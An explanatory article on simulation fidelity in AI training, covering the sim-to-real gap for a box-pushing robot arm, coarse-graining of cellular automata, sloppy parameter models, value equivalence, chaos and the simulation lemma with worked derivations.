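# Simulation fidelity: how far a simulation can be simplified, and how fast an AI can learn from it

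## What a simulation is and how it can differ from the world

A computer simulation runs a model of a system to show how that system would behave. Physicists first used the method on a large scale in the Manhattan Project, to model nuclear detonation. Weather forecasters, aircraft designers and car-crash engineers now rely on it every day. AI systems now practise in simulations too, because simulated practice is cheap, doesn't damage real equipment and can run faster than real time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. But a model always differs somewhat from the thing it models, so an AI system that does well in simulation may fail in the real world.

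In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026), a simulator is a program, a simulation is a run of that program, and the output of the run is data an AI system can learn from. People often use "simulator" and "simulation" interchangeably. For learning by trial and error, the simulator only has to return what happens next, given the current situation and an action.

### A robot pushing a box

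In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues trained a controller in a simulator to make a robot arm push a box across a table to a chosen spot, then ran it on the real arm. The box measured 17 by 10.5 cm, and the arm pushed it with a cylinder 3 cm thick.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the tool's position, the box's position, angle and weight, and the roughness of the table. The robot receives only part of this, called its *observation*. Here the observation is seven numbers that give the tool's position, the box's position and angle, and the last command. An *action* is a pair of numbers that shift the tool's target point. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, in this case −log(1 + d/δ), where d is the distance from the box to the goal and δ is a scaling constant. The reward is zero at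 the goal and negative everywhere else, and there is a fixed penalty if the arm tries to go somewhere it cannot reach. An attempt lasts at most 250 steps and succeeds if the box ends within 3 cm of the goal.

A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a small neural network. Its *return* is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counted for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

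The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that matter for a decision. The horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 it is about 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Training means adjusting the network until the return is high. Each policy in this experiment took a million steps to train. At 40 to 60 milliseconds per action, that would take 11 to 17 hours of pushing on the real arm, not counting the time someone would spend putting the box back.

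### Why simulators simplify

The real box moves continuously, but a simulator moves it in jumps. It computes the forces, applies them over a short interval called the time step, updates the positions and velocities, and repeats. Iannotta and colleagues used a time step of 5 milliseconds, so one action takes 8 to 12 jumps. Halving the time step doubles the number of jumps. According to the *XML Reference*, the manual of the widely used physics simulator MuJoCo, the time step affects the trade-off between speed and accuracy more than any other setting. The manual also advises users to make the step as large as they can if they want the simulation to run as fast as possible, as anyone training an AI system on millions of steps does.

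Large time steps can make simulated objects sink into each other or pass through each other between steps, and can make contact forces jitter (Kurtz and Castro, 2025, *CENIC*).

Most of the difficulty comes from contact. When two solids meet, both deform slightly, and the contact force is the sum of the resulting stresses over the area of contact. Robot simulators rarely compute that deformation in full. One shortcut lets the bodies overlap a little and pushes them apart in proportion to the overlap, like a spring. For hard materials the spring has to be very stiff, so the forces change within tiny intervals and the time step must shrink to match. The other shortcut allows no overlap. At every step, the program must then find a set of impulses that satisfies all the contact and friction constraints at once. In general this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every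 case quickly as the number of contacts grows. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes both difficulties, which explain why simulators differ from one another, since each uses a different approximation to run faster. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) sets out which physical laws each engine relaxes. The incentive to approximate is large because contact handling is among the most computationally demanding operations in a simulation, as *The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation* (2023) notes.

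Some of these approximations affect how a simulated box slides. In a family of fast methods that includes MuJoCo's, sliding objects hover slightly above the surface, at a height proportional to their speed. Kurtz and Castro point out that in MuJoCo this error does not vanish as the time step gets smaller, so more computing alone will not remove it.

Better algorithms can still improve the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Kurtz and Castro's method computes each step in two ways, uses the difference to estimate the error, and shortens the step only when the error is too big. They report that it matches the speed of ordinary robot simulators. They also simulated a peg wedged between the fingers of a gripper. Under an older integration method, the contact forces were noisy and wrong, but the problem wasn't visible in the positions until the gripper dropped the peg.

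### Fidelity in what respect?

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real environment in some stated respect. For the box, those respects are the physics, the parameters, the sensors and the behaviour of other agents. The physics is the form of the equations, such as whether contact happens at a point or over a patch, or how friction changes once the box starts to slide. The parameters are the numbers that go into those equations. The real boxes weighed between 283 and 824 grams, and a simulator with correct equations but the wrong mass will still get the push wrong. The sensors also introduce error. With the real arm, a camera-based tracker measures the position of the box imperfectly, and Iannotta and colleagues imitated this by adding random errors of about 3 mm and 3 degrees to the simulated readings. The behaviour of other agents doesn't matter when the arm works alone, but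 it does when a person reaches for the same box.

"High fidelity" means little until one has said which of these is meant, and for what question. MuJoCo, for instance, uses convex hulls to detect collisions, which amounts to shrink-wrapping every object. Shrink-wrap a mug and its mouth closes over. For a robot that pushes mugs around a table this hardly matters. For a robot that has to drop a spoon into one, the simulator is useless, unless somebody builds the mug out of several pieces. (Theorists have a precise version of this idea, value equivalence: a model can be wrong about a great deal and still give the right values for the decisions at hand.)

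Making a simulation more realistic in one respect can make the policy trained in it worse. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block by imitating a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. To control exactly how the simulation differed from reality, they repeated the work with a second, more detailed simulator standing in for reality. The training simulator's physics ignored momentum. Giving it the stand-in's physics made the policy perform 15.5% better, but giving it only the stand-in's images made the policy slightly worse. Their explanation is that the two settings call for different actions as long as the physics differs, and the policy relies on visible differences to tell them apart. Matching the images did help once the physics matched too.

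This result comes from one task, and there is no common unit for comparing an error in colour with an error in centre of mass, so it doesn't show that physics matters more than images in general. Wei and colleagues suggest that errors in physics may matter less in tasks that depend on recognising things.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Two different quantities tend to get confused here, and Aljalbout and colleagues define both. The *reality gap* is a difference between environments. Its two main parts are

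G_dyn = average over real (s, a) of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) )

G_perc = average over real s of D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) )

Here s is a state, a is an action, T gives the probabilities of the next state, O gives the probabilities of the sensor readings, and D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The formula gives the average difference between the simulator and the world, over situations that arise in reality, in what happens next and what the robot would sense.

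The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy π. It is the absolute difference between its expected return J in simulation and in reality:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Iannotta and colleagues measured something close to this for the box. They trained one policy on many simulated boxes of varied mass and friction (domain randomisation) without telling it which box it had. Its average total reward was −287 in simulation and −359 on the real arm, a gap of 72, and its success rate fell from 93% to 69%. When the weight inside the boxes could also sit off-centre, the reward gap grew to 160, and success fell from 68% to 32%. These are averages over three training runs, with 60 real attempts per test. The real tests used a different mix of boxes from the simulated tests, so some of the difference may come from the mix rather than the simulator.

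Either gap can be large while the other is small. If the simulated table is too slippery, so that each push moves the box 2 cm instead of the real 1.5 cm, nearly every predicted transition is wrong. But the policy receives the box's new position after every action and pushes again, so the real arm needs a few more pushes and loses a little return. *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (2025) describes a real robot in a similar situation. The robot photographs a cluttered scene, rebuilds it in a simulator, plans one push, carries it out and photographs the scene again. In one of the two cases shown, the simulated physics was inaccurate but reasonable, and the plan was still useful.

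Suppose the simulator is almost perfect, but the goal lies near the edge of the table, where the simulated friction is slightly too high. The box stops at the edge in simulation, but in reality it slides another centimetre and falls off, and the policy loses every later reward. The simulator's error is tiny when averaged over all situations, yet it causes a huge gap between simulated and real performance. Training can widen this gap, because a policy may learn to exploit situations where the simulator is wrong.

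Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that exact replication of the world is neither achievable nor necessary for transfer, and that the performance gap is the one to reduce. This seems right, but an arm that never touches the box would satisfy their stated objective of minimising the performance gap, since it earns the same low return in both worlds. People want a high return in reality, and a small performance gap only means that a policy's simulated score is a fair guide to its real one.

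### Where the reality gap comes from

The reality gap is a collection of many smaller gaps. The table gives the main ones from Aljalbout and colleagues' survey.

| Source | What the simulator gets wrong | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Points and springs replace deforming materials and changing friction | Objects slip, grasps become unstable |
| Parameter values | Mass and friction are hard to measure and drift over time | Movements overshoot or undershoot |
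| Actuators | Simulated motors respond at once; real ones have lag, backlash and dead zones | Jerky, delayed or unstable motion, especially at speed |
| Batteries | Voltage drops under load and with age, and few simulators include this | Less torque than the motion needs |
| Sensors | Simple random noise replaces noise that depends on distance, surface and motion | The policy fails on noise unlike any in training |
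| Numerical integration | Time advances in steps, with a small error in each | Performance degrades over long tasks |
| Human behaviour | Simulated people follow preset motions and basic reactions | The policy exploits reactions that real people do not have |

These sources of error need different remedies. Smaller time steps reduce integration error but require more computation, and a wrong mass can be corrected by weighing the object. Turbulent air is harder to simulate because it is chaotic. Even with perfect equations, a tiny difference at the start grows until the prediction is useless. Nobody has the equations for human behaviour. Some sources of error are not physical. For example, real robots often run within safety limits, such as virtual walls, that nobody thought to include in the simulator.

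### Kinds of simulator, and tasks with no gap

The box simulator uses hand-written physics, in which people write the equations and the computer solves them. Liu and David describe many related simulations, from fluid dynamics to factory models that jump from one event to the next.

A second kind is learned from data. Instead of writing equations, researchers train a neural network on recordings of what happened and use it to predict what happens next. Such a network is often called a world model. Simulators often combine the two kinds. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a drone simulator in which a hand-written aerodynamic model computes most of the forces and a neural network adds those it misses.

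Researchers were simulating people before current AI existed. In agent-based simulation, each person is a small program with its own rules. Liu and David cite a case in which such a model of people moving around a building produced the data for a detector of suspicious movements. Researchers can now also ask a language model to play the person.

The last kind is the software task environment, such as a copy of a code repository with its tests or a mock online shop where an AI agent clicks and types. The code in the repository runs just as it would anywhere else, but the environment has to imitate or leave out the surroundings, such as customers, colleagues and live traffic.

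For a few tasks, the simulation is identical to the real task. A program that applies the rules of chess implements chess exactly, and the proof checker used in training can be the same one used to check the final proofs. T_sim and T_real are then the same function, so the reality gap is zero by definition. This holds only for the task as the rules define it. A chess program trained against itself may still meet an opponent who plays quite differently, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended.

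## What a model can leave out and still predict

Every simulator leaves something out, except those for chess, formal proofs and a few similar tasks. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this does no harm. The clearest results are for cellular automata, which are simple enough to check by hand.

### Systems with no shortcut

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at the same moment. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying them systematically in the 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. This is rule 146:

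| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the middle cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From most starting rows, rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random and never settles. Wolfram conjectured that most rules like this are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find the row after a million steps much faster than computing all million steps. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. If he is right, the prospects for fast simulation look poor, because a faithful simulator of an irreducible system has to do about as much work as the system itself.

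In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that this pessimism assumes the forecaster wants every detail. Someone who asks about the pressure of a gas doesn't want the position of each molecule. So they looked for a *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description by one with fewer variables that follows its own rule. Let A be the original rule, B a simpler rule, and P a map that turns each block of N cells into a single cell. The condition is

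P(N steps of A from x) = one step of B from P(x), for every starting row x

Simplifying A's starting state and then running B must give the same result as running A and then simplifying its final state. If this holds for one step of B, it holds for any number of steps, so anyone who only wants the coarse picture can run B alone. B has one cell for every N cells of A and takes one step for every N steps of A, so it needs roughly 1/N² as much computation.

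The condition fails whenever two rows look the same after simplification but have futures that look different.

### Rule 146 by hand

Group the cells of rule 146 in threes. An obvious way to simplify is by majority vote, so that 110 becomes 1 and 100 becomes 0, and physicists often do use majority votes for this. Here it doesn't work. The nine cells 000 000 000 simplify to 0 0 0, and three steps later the middle block is still 000. The nine cells 001 000 000 also simplify to 0 0 0, but they develop like this (the row loses a cell at each end every step, because the end cells lack a neighbour):

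001000000 → 1010000 → 00100 → 101

The majority value in 101 is 1. Two rows that looked identical now look different, so no rule for the simplified cells can predict both correctly.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplification is odder. It replaces each block of three cells with a 1 if the block is 111 and a 0 otherwise. The rule that the simplified cells follow depends on which rows lead to 111. Five cells determine the next three, and each of the three overlapping triples in those five must be 111, 100 or 001, the patterns that produce a 1. If the first triple is 100, the second starts with 00 and must be 001, so the third starts with 01 and produces a 0. If the first triple is 001, the second starts with 01 and produces a 0. The first triple must therefore be 111, which forces the other two cells to be 1 as well, so only 11111 becomes 111.

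All five cells were 1, so the seven cells one step earlier were all 1, and so were the nine cells one step before that. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were 111 at the start. This means a simplified cell's next value is 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. That is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, in which every stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends.

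So a rule that looks random has an exact summary that is trivial to predict, though the summary is informative only for rows that start with long stretches of 1s. If coin flips set the starting cells, the chance that a given block is 111 is 1 in 8. Three steps later it is 1 in 512, and after three more it is 1 in 32,768. Rule 128 then correctly predicts almost nothing but 0s, while the original row keeps changing.

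A more useful case is rule 184, a traffic model in which each 1 is a car that moves one place to the right if the next place is empty and otherwise waits. In a longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the places in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one car or two. These three values follow their own rule, which shows where the jams and empty stretches are but leaves out which of the two places a single car occupies.

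### Two kinds of detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish between detail that is relevant to a system's future and detail that is not. The cellular automaton Rule 146 has both. Certain blocks of six cells have exactly the same effect on everything that follows, so merging them loses nothing in the long run. Merging removes 2 of the 64 possible six-cell blocks, and 652 of the 2,048 possible eleven-cell blocks. The resulting automaton takes somewhat less computation to run and behaves just as wildly as the original.

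Simplifying rule 146 to rule 128 drops relevant detail. A change to a short stretch of the starting row can spread without limit through the detailed pattern, yet the simplified pattern stays the same as long as the change creates or destroys no 111 block. Large simplifications usually discard details that affect the system but not the answer to the question being asked. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that "redundant" is therefore a partly subjective label, because it depends on which coarse description someone wants. The system still restricts the choice, as the failure of majority voting shows.

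### How often it works

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules of every degree of apparent complexity. This falls short of refuting Wolfram, because rule 110 is the only elementary rule they knew to be irreducible, and their drastic simplification of it is uninformative. Rule 110 is a universal computer, which means it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, but it can never produce the string 01010. The simplification replaces each block of five cells with 1 if the block is 01010 and with 0 otherwise, so after the first coarse step the simplified row is all 0s forever. The prediction is exact, but it only rules out that one string.

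They did better with a universal automaton that has 14 possible values per cell. One of its simplified versions tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. But the original design left part of the automaton's rule unspecified, and the two physicists filled the gaps with the simplest option, leaving the cell unchanged. Rule 146 is a better example of a rule that looks complex and has an informative summary, but nobody had proved it irreducible.

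The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the rules obtained from them by mirroring, swapping 0 and 1, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only because they ran out of computing power. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, gave the general idea some support by finding that the proportion of rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched every way of simplifying one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16. Dzwinel and Magiera claimed in the title of a 2015 paper to have found irreducible elementary automata, but Song and Grochow, who cite that paper, still list the question as open.

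Rule 30 has no irrelevant detail to merge, because two rows that differ in only a few cells never become the same. The rule computes x XOR (y OR z), where x is the left neighbour, so flipping x always flips the result. The rightmost cell where the rows differ is the left neighbour of the next cell along, so one step later that cell differs too. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) proves that, for all rules with this property, the edge of the difference keeps moving and never dies out. The trick used with rule 110 fails too, because any rule with this property, on the left or the right, can produce every possible string. *Structural Properties of Non-Linear Cellular Automata* (2025) gives the theorem. The tables of rules 45, 106 and 154 show that they also have the property, so there is reason to expect the same problems with them.

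This doesn't prove that the 16 rules lack a coarse-graining, since Rule 150 has the same property and simplifies to itself. But it weakens part of the argument that limited computing power is why no coarse-graining was found for them, because much of Israeli and Goldenfeld's evidence that nearly every rule simplifies at a large enough scale came from strings that a rule cannot produce.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) takes the optimistic reading much further. It argues that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. Its example is air, which obeys the simple gas law pV = nRT even though its molecules move chaotically. The example is fair, but the general claim goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has found the right variables for rule 30, and there may not be any. *Software in the natural world* (2024) is more careful. It calls a level of a system "computationally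 closed" when the level's coarse states follow a rule of their own, and it treats closure as a property of only some levels. This extends Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition well beyond automata.

### Models in which most numbers hardly matter

Engineers rarely get an exact coarse-graining. More often they have equations they roughly trust and many parameter values they don't, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The *Fisher information matrix* can help them decide which parameters are worth measuring.

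Suppose a model predicts a set of measurements, each with the same amount of random error. Let J be the table of sensitivities, where each entry is the change in one prediction per unit change in one parameter. With the size of the random error as the unit, the matrix is

g = JᵀJ

If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the predictions move by a squared distance of δᵀgδ. The eigenvectors of g are combinations of parameters, and the eigenvalues give how strongly the predictions respond to each combination. Physicists call a combination *stiff* if its eigenvalue is large and *sloppy* if it is small. (A more general formula covers models that predict probabilities.)

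The standard example, in Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, is a sum of decaying exponentials. Imagine two radioactive substances that start in equal amounts and decay at rates θ₁ and θ₂ per hour, while an instrument measures only the total:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

If both rates are 1, a small change in either has the same effect on the total, so the two columns of J are identical and every entry of g is the same number, a. The eigenvalues of g are then 2a, for raising both rates together, and 0, for raising one while lowering the other equally. In the actual curves, raising both rates to 1.1 reduces the total after an hour by 9.5%, while raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 increases it by only 0.5%.

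With rates of 1 and 1.2, and measurements after one, two and three hours, the eigenvalues are about 0.36 and 0.0013. Estimating the sloppy combination as precisely as the stiff one would take about 280 times as much data, but predicting the total over those few hours doesn't require a precise estimate of it.

The difference between the two decay rates can matter for a different question, such as how much material is left after ten hours. By then, most of what remains is the substance that decays more slowly, and the pair with rates 0.9 and 1.1 leaves 54% more material than the pair with equal rates. More generally, Transtrum and colleagues state that a model with badly known parameters still predicts well if its predictions depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data it was fitted to.

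They report the same pattern in models from many fields, including seventeen from systems biology. The eigenvalues typically fall by a similar factor from each combination to the next, with no sharp line between stiff and sloppy combinations. These values also depend on the choice of units. Expressing one rate in kilohertz instead of hertz multiplies its row and column of the matrix by 1,000 but leaves every prediction unchanged. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measured how far the predictions can move when parameters go to their extremes. This distance doesn't depend on units, and they found a similar hierarchy in it.

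### Where the sloppiness comes from

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, looked for the origin of this pattern in two systems that physicists already understood, one of which was diffusion. Particles start at one point on a line of sites, and at each step a particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right, so seven parameters describe the hops. After a single step, the particles' positions reveal all seven separately, and no combination matters more than another. As the steps accumulate, three combinations dominate: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the average drift, and the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread. The remaining combinations become harder to detect.

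Two models of hopping particles show why. In the first, each particle hops one site left or right with probability ½ each. In the second, it stays put with probability ¾ and hops two sites left or right with probability ⅛ each. The average squared hop is 1 in both. After one step the particles are distributed very differently in the two models, but after 100 steps both give nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 sites. A simulator of the spread could use either model, and a physicist could not work out which was right by measuring the spread. Machta and colleagues make the same point about water. A physicist can predict a diffusion measurement without knowing the angle of the bonds in a water molecule, and can't work out the angle from the measurement.

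Their other system was the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of sites that each point up or down and influence sites nearby. They used a 64 by 64 grid with 13 parameters, held at the critical point, where patches of every size form. They then observed fewer and fewer of the sites while still running the full model. Two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the external magnetic field, kept nearly all their influence on the sites still observed. The influence of the other combinations shrank each time they observed fewer sites.

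Both systems are sloppy only when they are observed coarsely rather than in full. Machta and colleagues add that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time should show no hierarchy at all, so sloppiness depends on both the model and the measurements.

The box from the previous section works the same way. Pushing a box slowly across a table takes a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the strength of gravity. A 400-gram box with μ = 0.5 and an 800-gram box with μ = 0.25 therefore take the same force to push, so we can't tell them apart from slow pushes alone. But if the arm lets go while the box is moving at speed v, it slides a further v²/(2μg), which doesn't depend on the mass. At half a metre per second, that is about 2.5 cm for the lighter box and 5 cm for the heavier one. An engineer who tunes a simulator on slow pushes can therefore get the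 product μm exactly right but still get the sliding distance wrong.

### Simplifying for a decision

A simulator that trains a policy only has to lead to good choices and doesn't have to predict any particular measurement. It can therefore use some simplifications that a physicist would reject, but not all of those that a physicist would accept.

The strictest standard is *bisimulation*, which Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) developed for decision problems in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. This is Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition with actions and rewards added. If a lamp flickers in the background without affecting the box or the reward, a model can merge states that differ only in whether the lamp is on and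 still predict the box and the reward equally well.

The reward condition is essential. In *Renormalized Cellular Intelligence*, a working manuscript on groups of communicating agents, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the simplified system follows its own dynamical rule exactly but gives the wrong answer for how much the agents gain by communicating. The simplification merges agents that each hold a different piece of the information, so a merged agent already has what its members could have learned only by communicating, and the gain disappears.

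Bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. Two boxes are not bisimilar if they behave alike under every sensible push but differently under one that would knock them off the table. Looser kinds of *state abstraction* merge states when each action leads to the same return under the best policy, or merely when the same action is best. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered these abstractions from strictest to loosest in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. They found that if merged states share only their best action, a standard learning method that works on the merged states may never find that action.

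### Value equivalence

Merging states is one way to simplify. Another is to keep the states and allow the model to be wrong about what happens next, as long as the errors cancel in the calculations a decision depends on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many planning methods start from a guess v at how good each state is and improve it by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

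(T_π v)(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action that π chooses in state s, s′ is the state that follows, r is the reward and γ the discount factor. Write T̃_π for the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

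With few policies and few functions, many wrong models pass. Fewer pass as the sets grow, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only the perfect model passes. When v is 0 everywhere, the calculation returns the reward alone, so the model's rewards must be right. When v is 1 in one state and 0 in all others, the calculation adds γ times the probability of moving to that state. The full set includes such a function for each state, so every probability must be right too. A function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off would require the model to predict whether the lamp will be on.

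That is an unreasonable demand, because most such functions are not the value of anything. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), by Grimm and colleagues, replaces it. Let v_π(s) be the expected return from state s under policy π in the real environment, and ṽ_π(s) the same quantity in the model. The new condition is

v_π = ṽ_π for every π in Π

This condition involves no arbitrary functions, and many models can satisfy it even when Π includes every possible policy. Suppose the last push of an attempt sends the box to one of two spots with equal probability, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. A model in which the box always stops at a third spot, worth 5, gets the box's final position wrong every time but still gives every policy the correct expected return. It therefore ranks all policies correctly, and the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

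A model that is value equivalent for one reward may be badly wrong for another, whereas a perfect model works for all of them. For example, if the robot's owner decides that a 0 is unacceptable, the model with the third spot becomes useless because it contains no 0s.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that shows the idea works in practice. MuZero isn't given the rules of the game. Its network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, predicts how the list changes after each candidate move, and uses the list to estimate the reward, the value of the position and the likely good moves. Training corrects only those three estimates, so the list doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero matched the performance at Go, chess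 and shogi of its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules. Grimm and colleagues later showed that MuZero's training can be understood as reducing an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence.

MuZero could learn which details to ignore because it practised on the real game, whose outcomes supplied the values its model had to match. But it had those values only for policies close to the ones it played. For a robot, collecting such values means running the robot, the expense a simulator is supposed to avoid.

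### Chaos

In a chaotic system such as turbulent air, a small error in the starting state grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) after time t, until it is as large as the system allows. The constant λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. If the starting error is ε and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the prediction is good for a time of about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the starting measurements. With λ = 0.5 per day, errors double every 1.4 days, so measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by (ln 10)/0.5, or about 4.6 days. Another 4.6 days requires measurements ten times more accurate again. Errors in the simulator's equations add to the measurement errors and also tend to grow as the horizon lengthens.

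The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems, and spread from the small to the large. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be a limit to how far ahead we can forecast, however good the instruments.

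All this concerns the *trajectory*, or what happens when. The *statistics*, or how often each kind of thing happens, can remain predictable long after the trajectory no longer is. One example is the sequence made by repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and keeping only the fractional part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so someone who knows only the first 30 digits of the starting number knows nothing about where the sequence will be after 30 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below ½.

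Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an intermediate case, a chaotic system with two separate regions, either of which can capture the trajectory permanently. A coarse description can record which region the system ends up in and omit its path within that region, which is hopeless to predict anyway.

A simulation with the correct equation can still get the statistics completely wrong, as a naive program for the doubling example does. An ordinary computer stores about 53 binary digits of a number, and each step deletes one, so after fifty-odd steps the number is exactly 0 and stays there. The error comes from rounding, which would be harmless in most calculations.

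A simulation used to train a policy often only has to match the statistics of the real environment. A drone can practise in simulated wind whose gusts have realistic strength, duration and frequency, even if they differ from the particular gusts it will meet later. Because the drone can sense its own motion and correct for it, it only has to predict the wind a moment ahead. But the statistics have to include the events that decide the outcome. If the simulated wind has the right average but lacks the rare violent gust, the policy may score well in simulation and then crash on the first stormy day.

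### Knowing what to drop

In each of these cases, what someone can leave out depends on what they want to know, and finding out tends to require the full system they hoped to avoid using. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to run each rule on every possible group of three blocks before they could test any simplification. Computing the Fisher information matrix requires the sensitivities of the full model, and value equivalence requires the real returns. The effort is worthwhile when the same simplification can then be used for millions of runs, as the diffusion equation has worked for every liquid that physicists have tried it on.

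The Fisher matrix is less useful for a new machine or an unfamiliar task, because it ranks only the parameters already in the model and can't reveal a process that nobody included. Engineers discover some of these processes only when something breaks, as has happened with rockets. A simulator's builder therefore has to guess what matters before the evidence is available, and a policy trained in that simulator depends on that guess.

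## How a simulator's errors become bad decisions

When the builder guesses wrongly, the simulator mispredicts what happens next, and the returns computed in it are wrong too. The *simulation lemma* gives an upper bound on the error in those returns. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who proved it in 2002.

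### The simulation lemma

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets the rewards right but the transitions slightly wrong. One way to measure the error is *total variation*, the share of probability that would have to move to make the simulator's prediction match the real probabilities. If a push knocks the box off the table 3% of the time and the simulator predicts 2%, the total variation is 1%. Let ε be the largest such error across all states and actions.

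Let V(s) be the real value of a policy from state s, meaning its expected return from there, and V̂(s) its value in the simulator. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, s′. The rewards are the same, so they cancel when we subtract:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ [ real average of V(s′) − simulated average of V̂(s′) ]

Now add and subtract the real average of V̂(s′):

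V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · real average of [ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ] + γ [ real average of V̂(s′) − simulated average of V̂(s′) ]

The first term is the same gap one step later, and the second is the new error from this step. No value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so moving a share ε of the probability changes an average value by at most ε/(1−γ). If Δ is the largest gap in any state, then

Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1−γ), which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

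The horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared because a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong, and each mistake can spoil more of what follows. With ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100. With 1,000 steps, the bound is 9,990, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1,000 anyway. Luo and colleagues say this growth is why some researchers run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time. Mistakes in the rewards have a smaller effect. If each simulated reward is off by up to 0.01, that adds at most 1 to the error over a horizon of 100 steps.

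### A tighter bound

Imagine a machine that pays 1 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.99 its value is 100. The simulator is right about the payments, but at each step it has a 1% chance of ending the task for good. Its value for the machine is

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25

The simulator is out by 49.75, which is terrible, but only half of what the lemma allows.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains that the bound derived above is loose because it adds a new error of ε at every step, even for simulated runs that have already gone wrong. With ε = 0.01, these errors add up to 100% of the probability after 100 steps and 200% after 200, which is impossible. Each step actually preserves at least 1−ε of the remaining overlap between the simulated and real distributions, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1−ε)ᵗ. With the same ε, that is 37%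 after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

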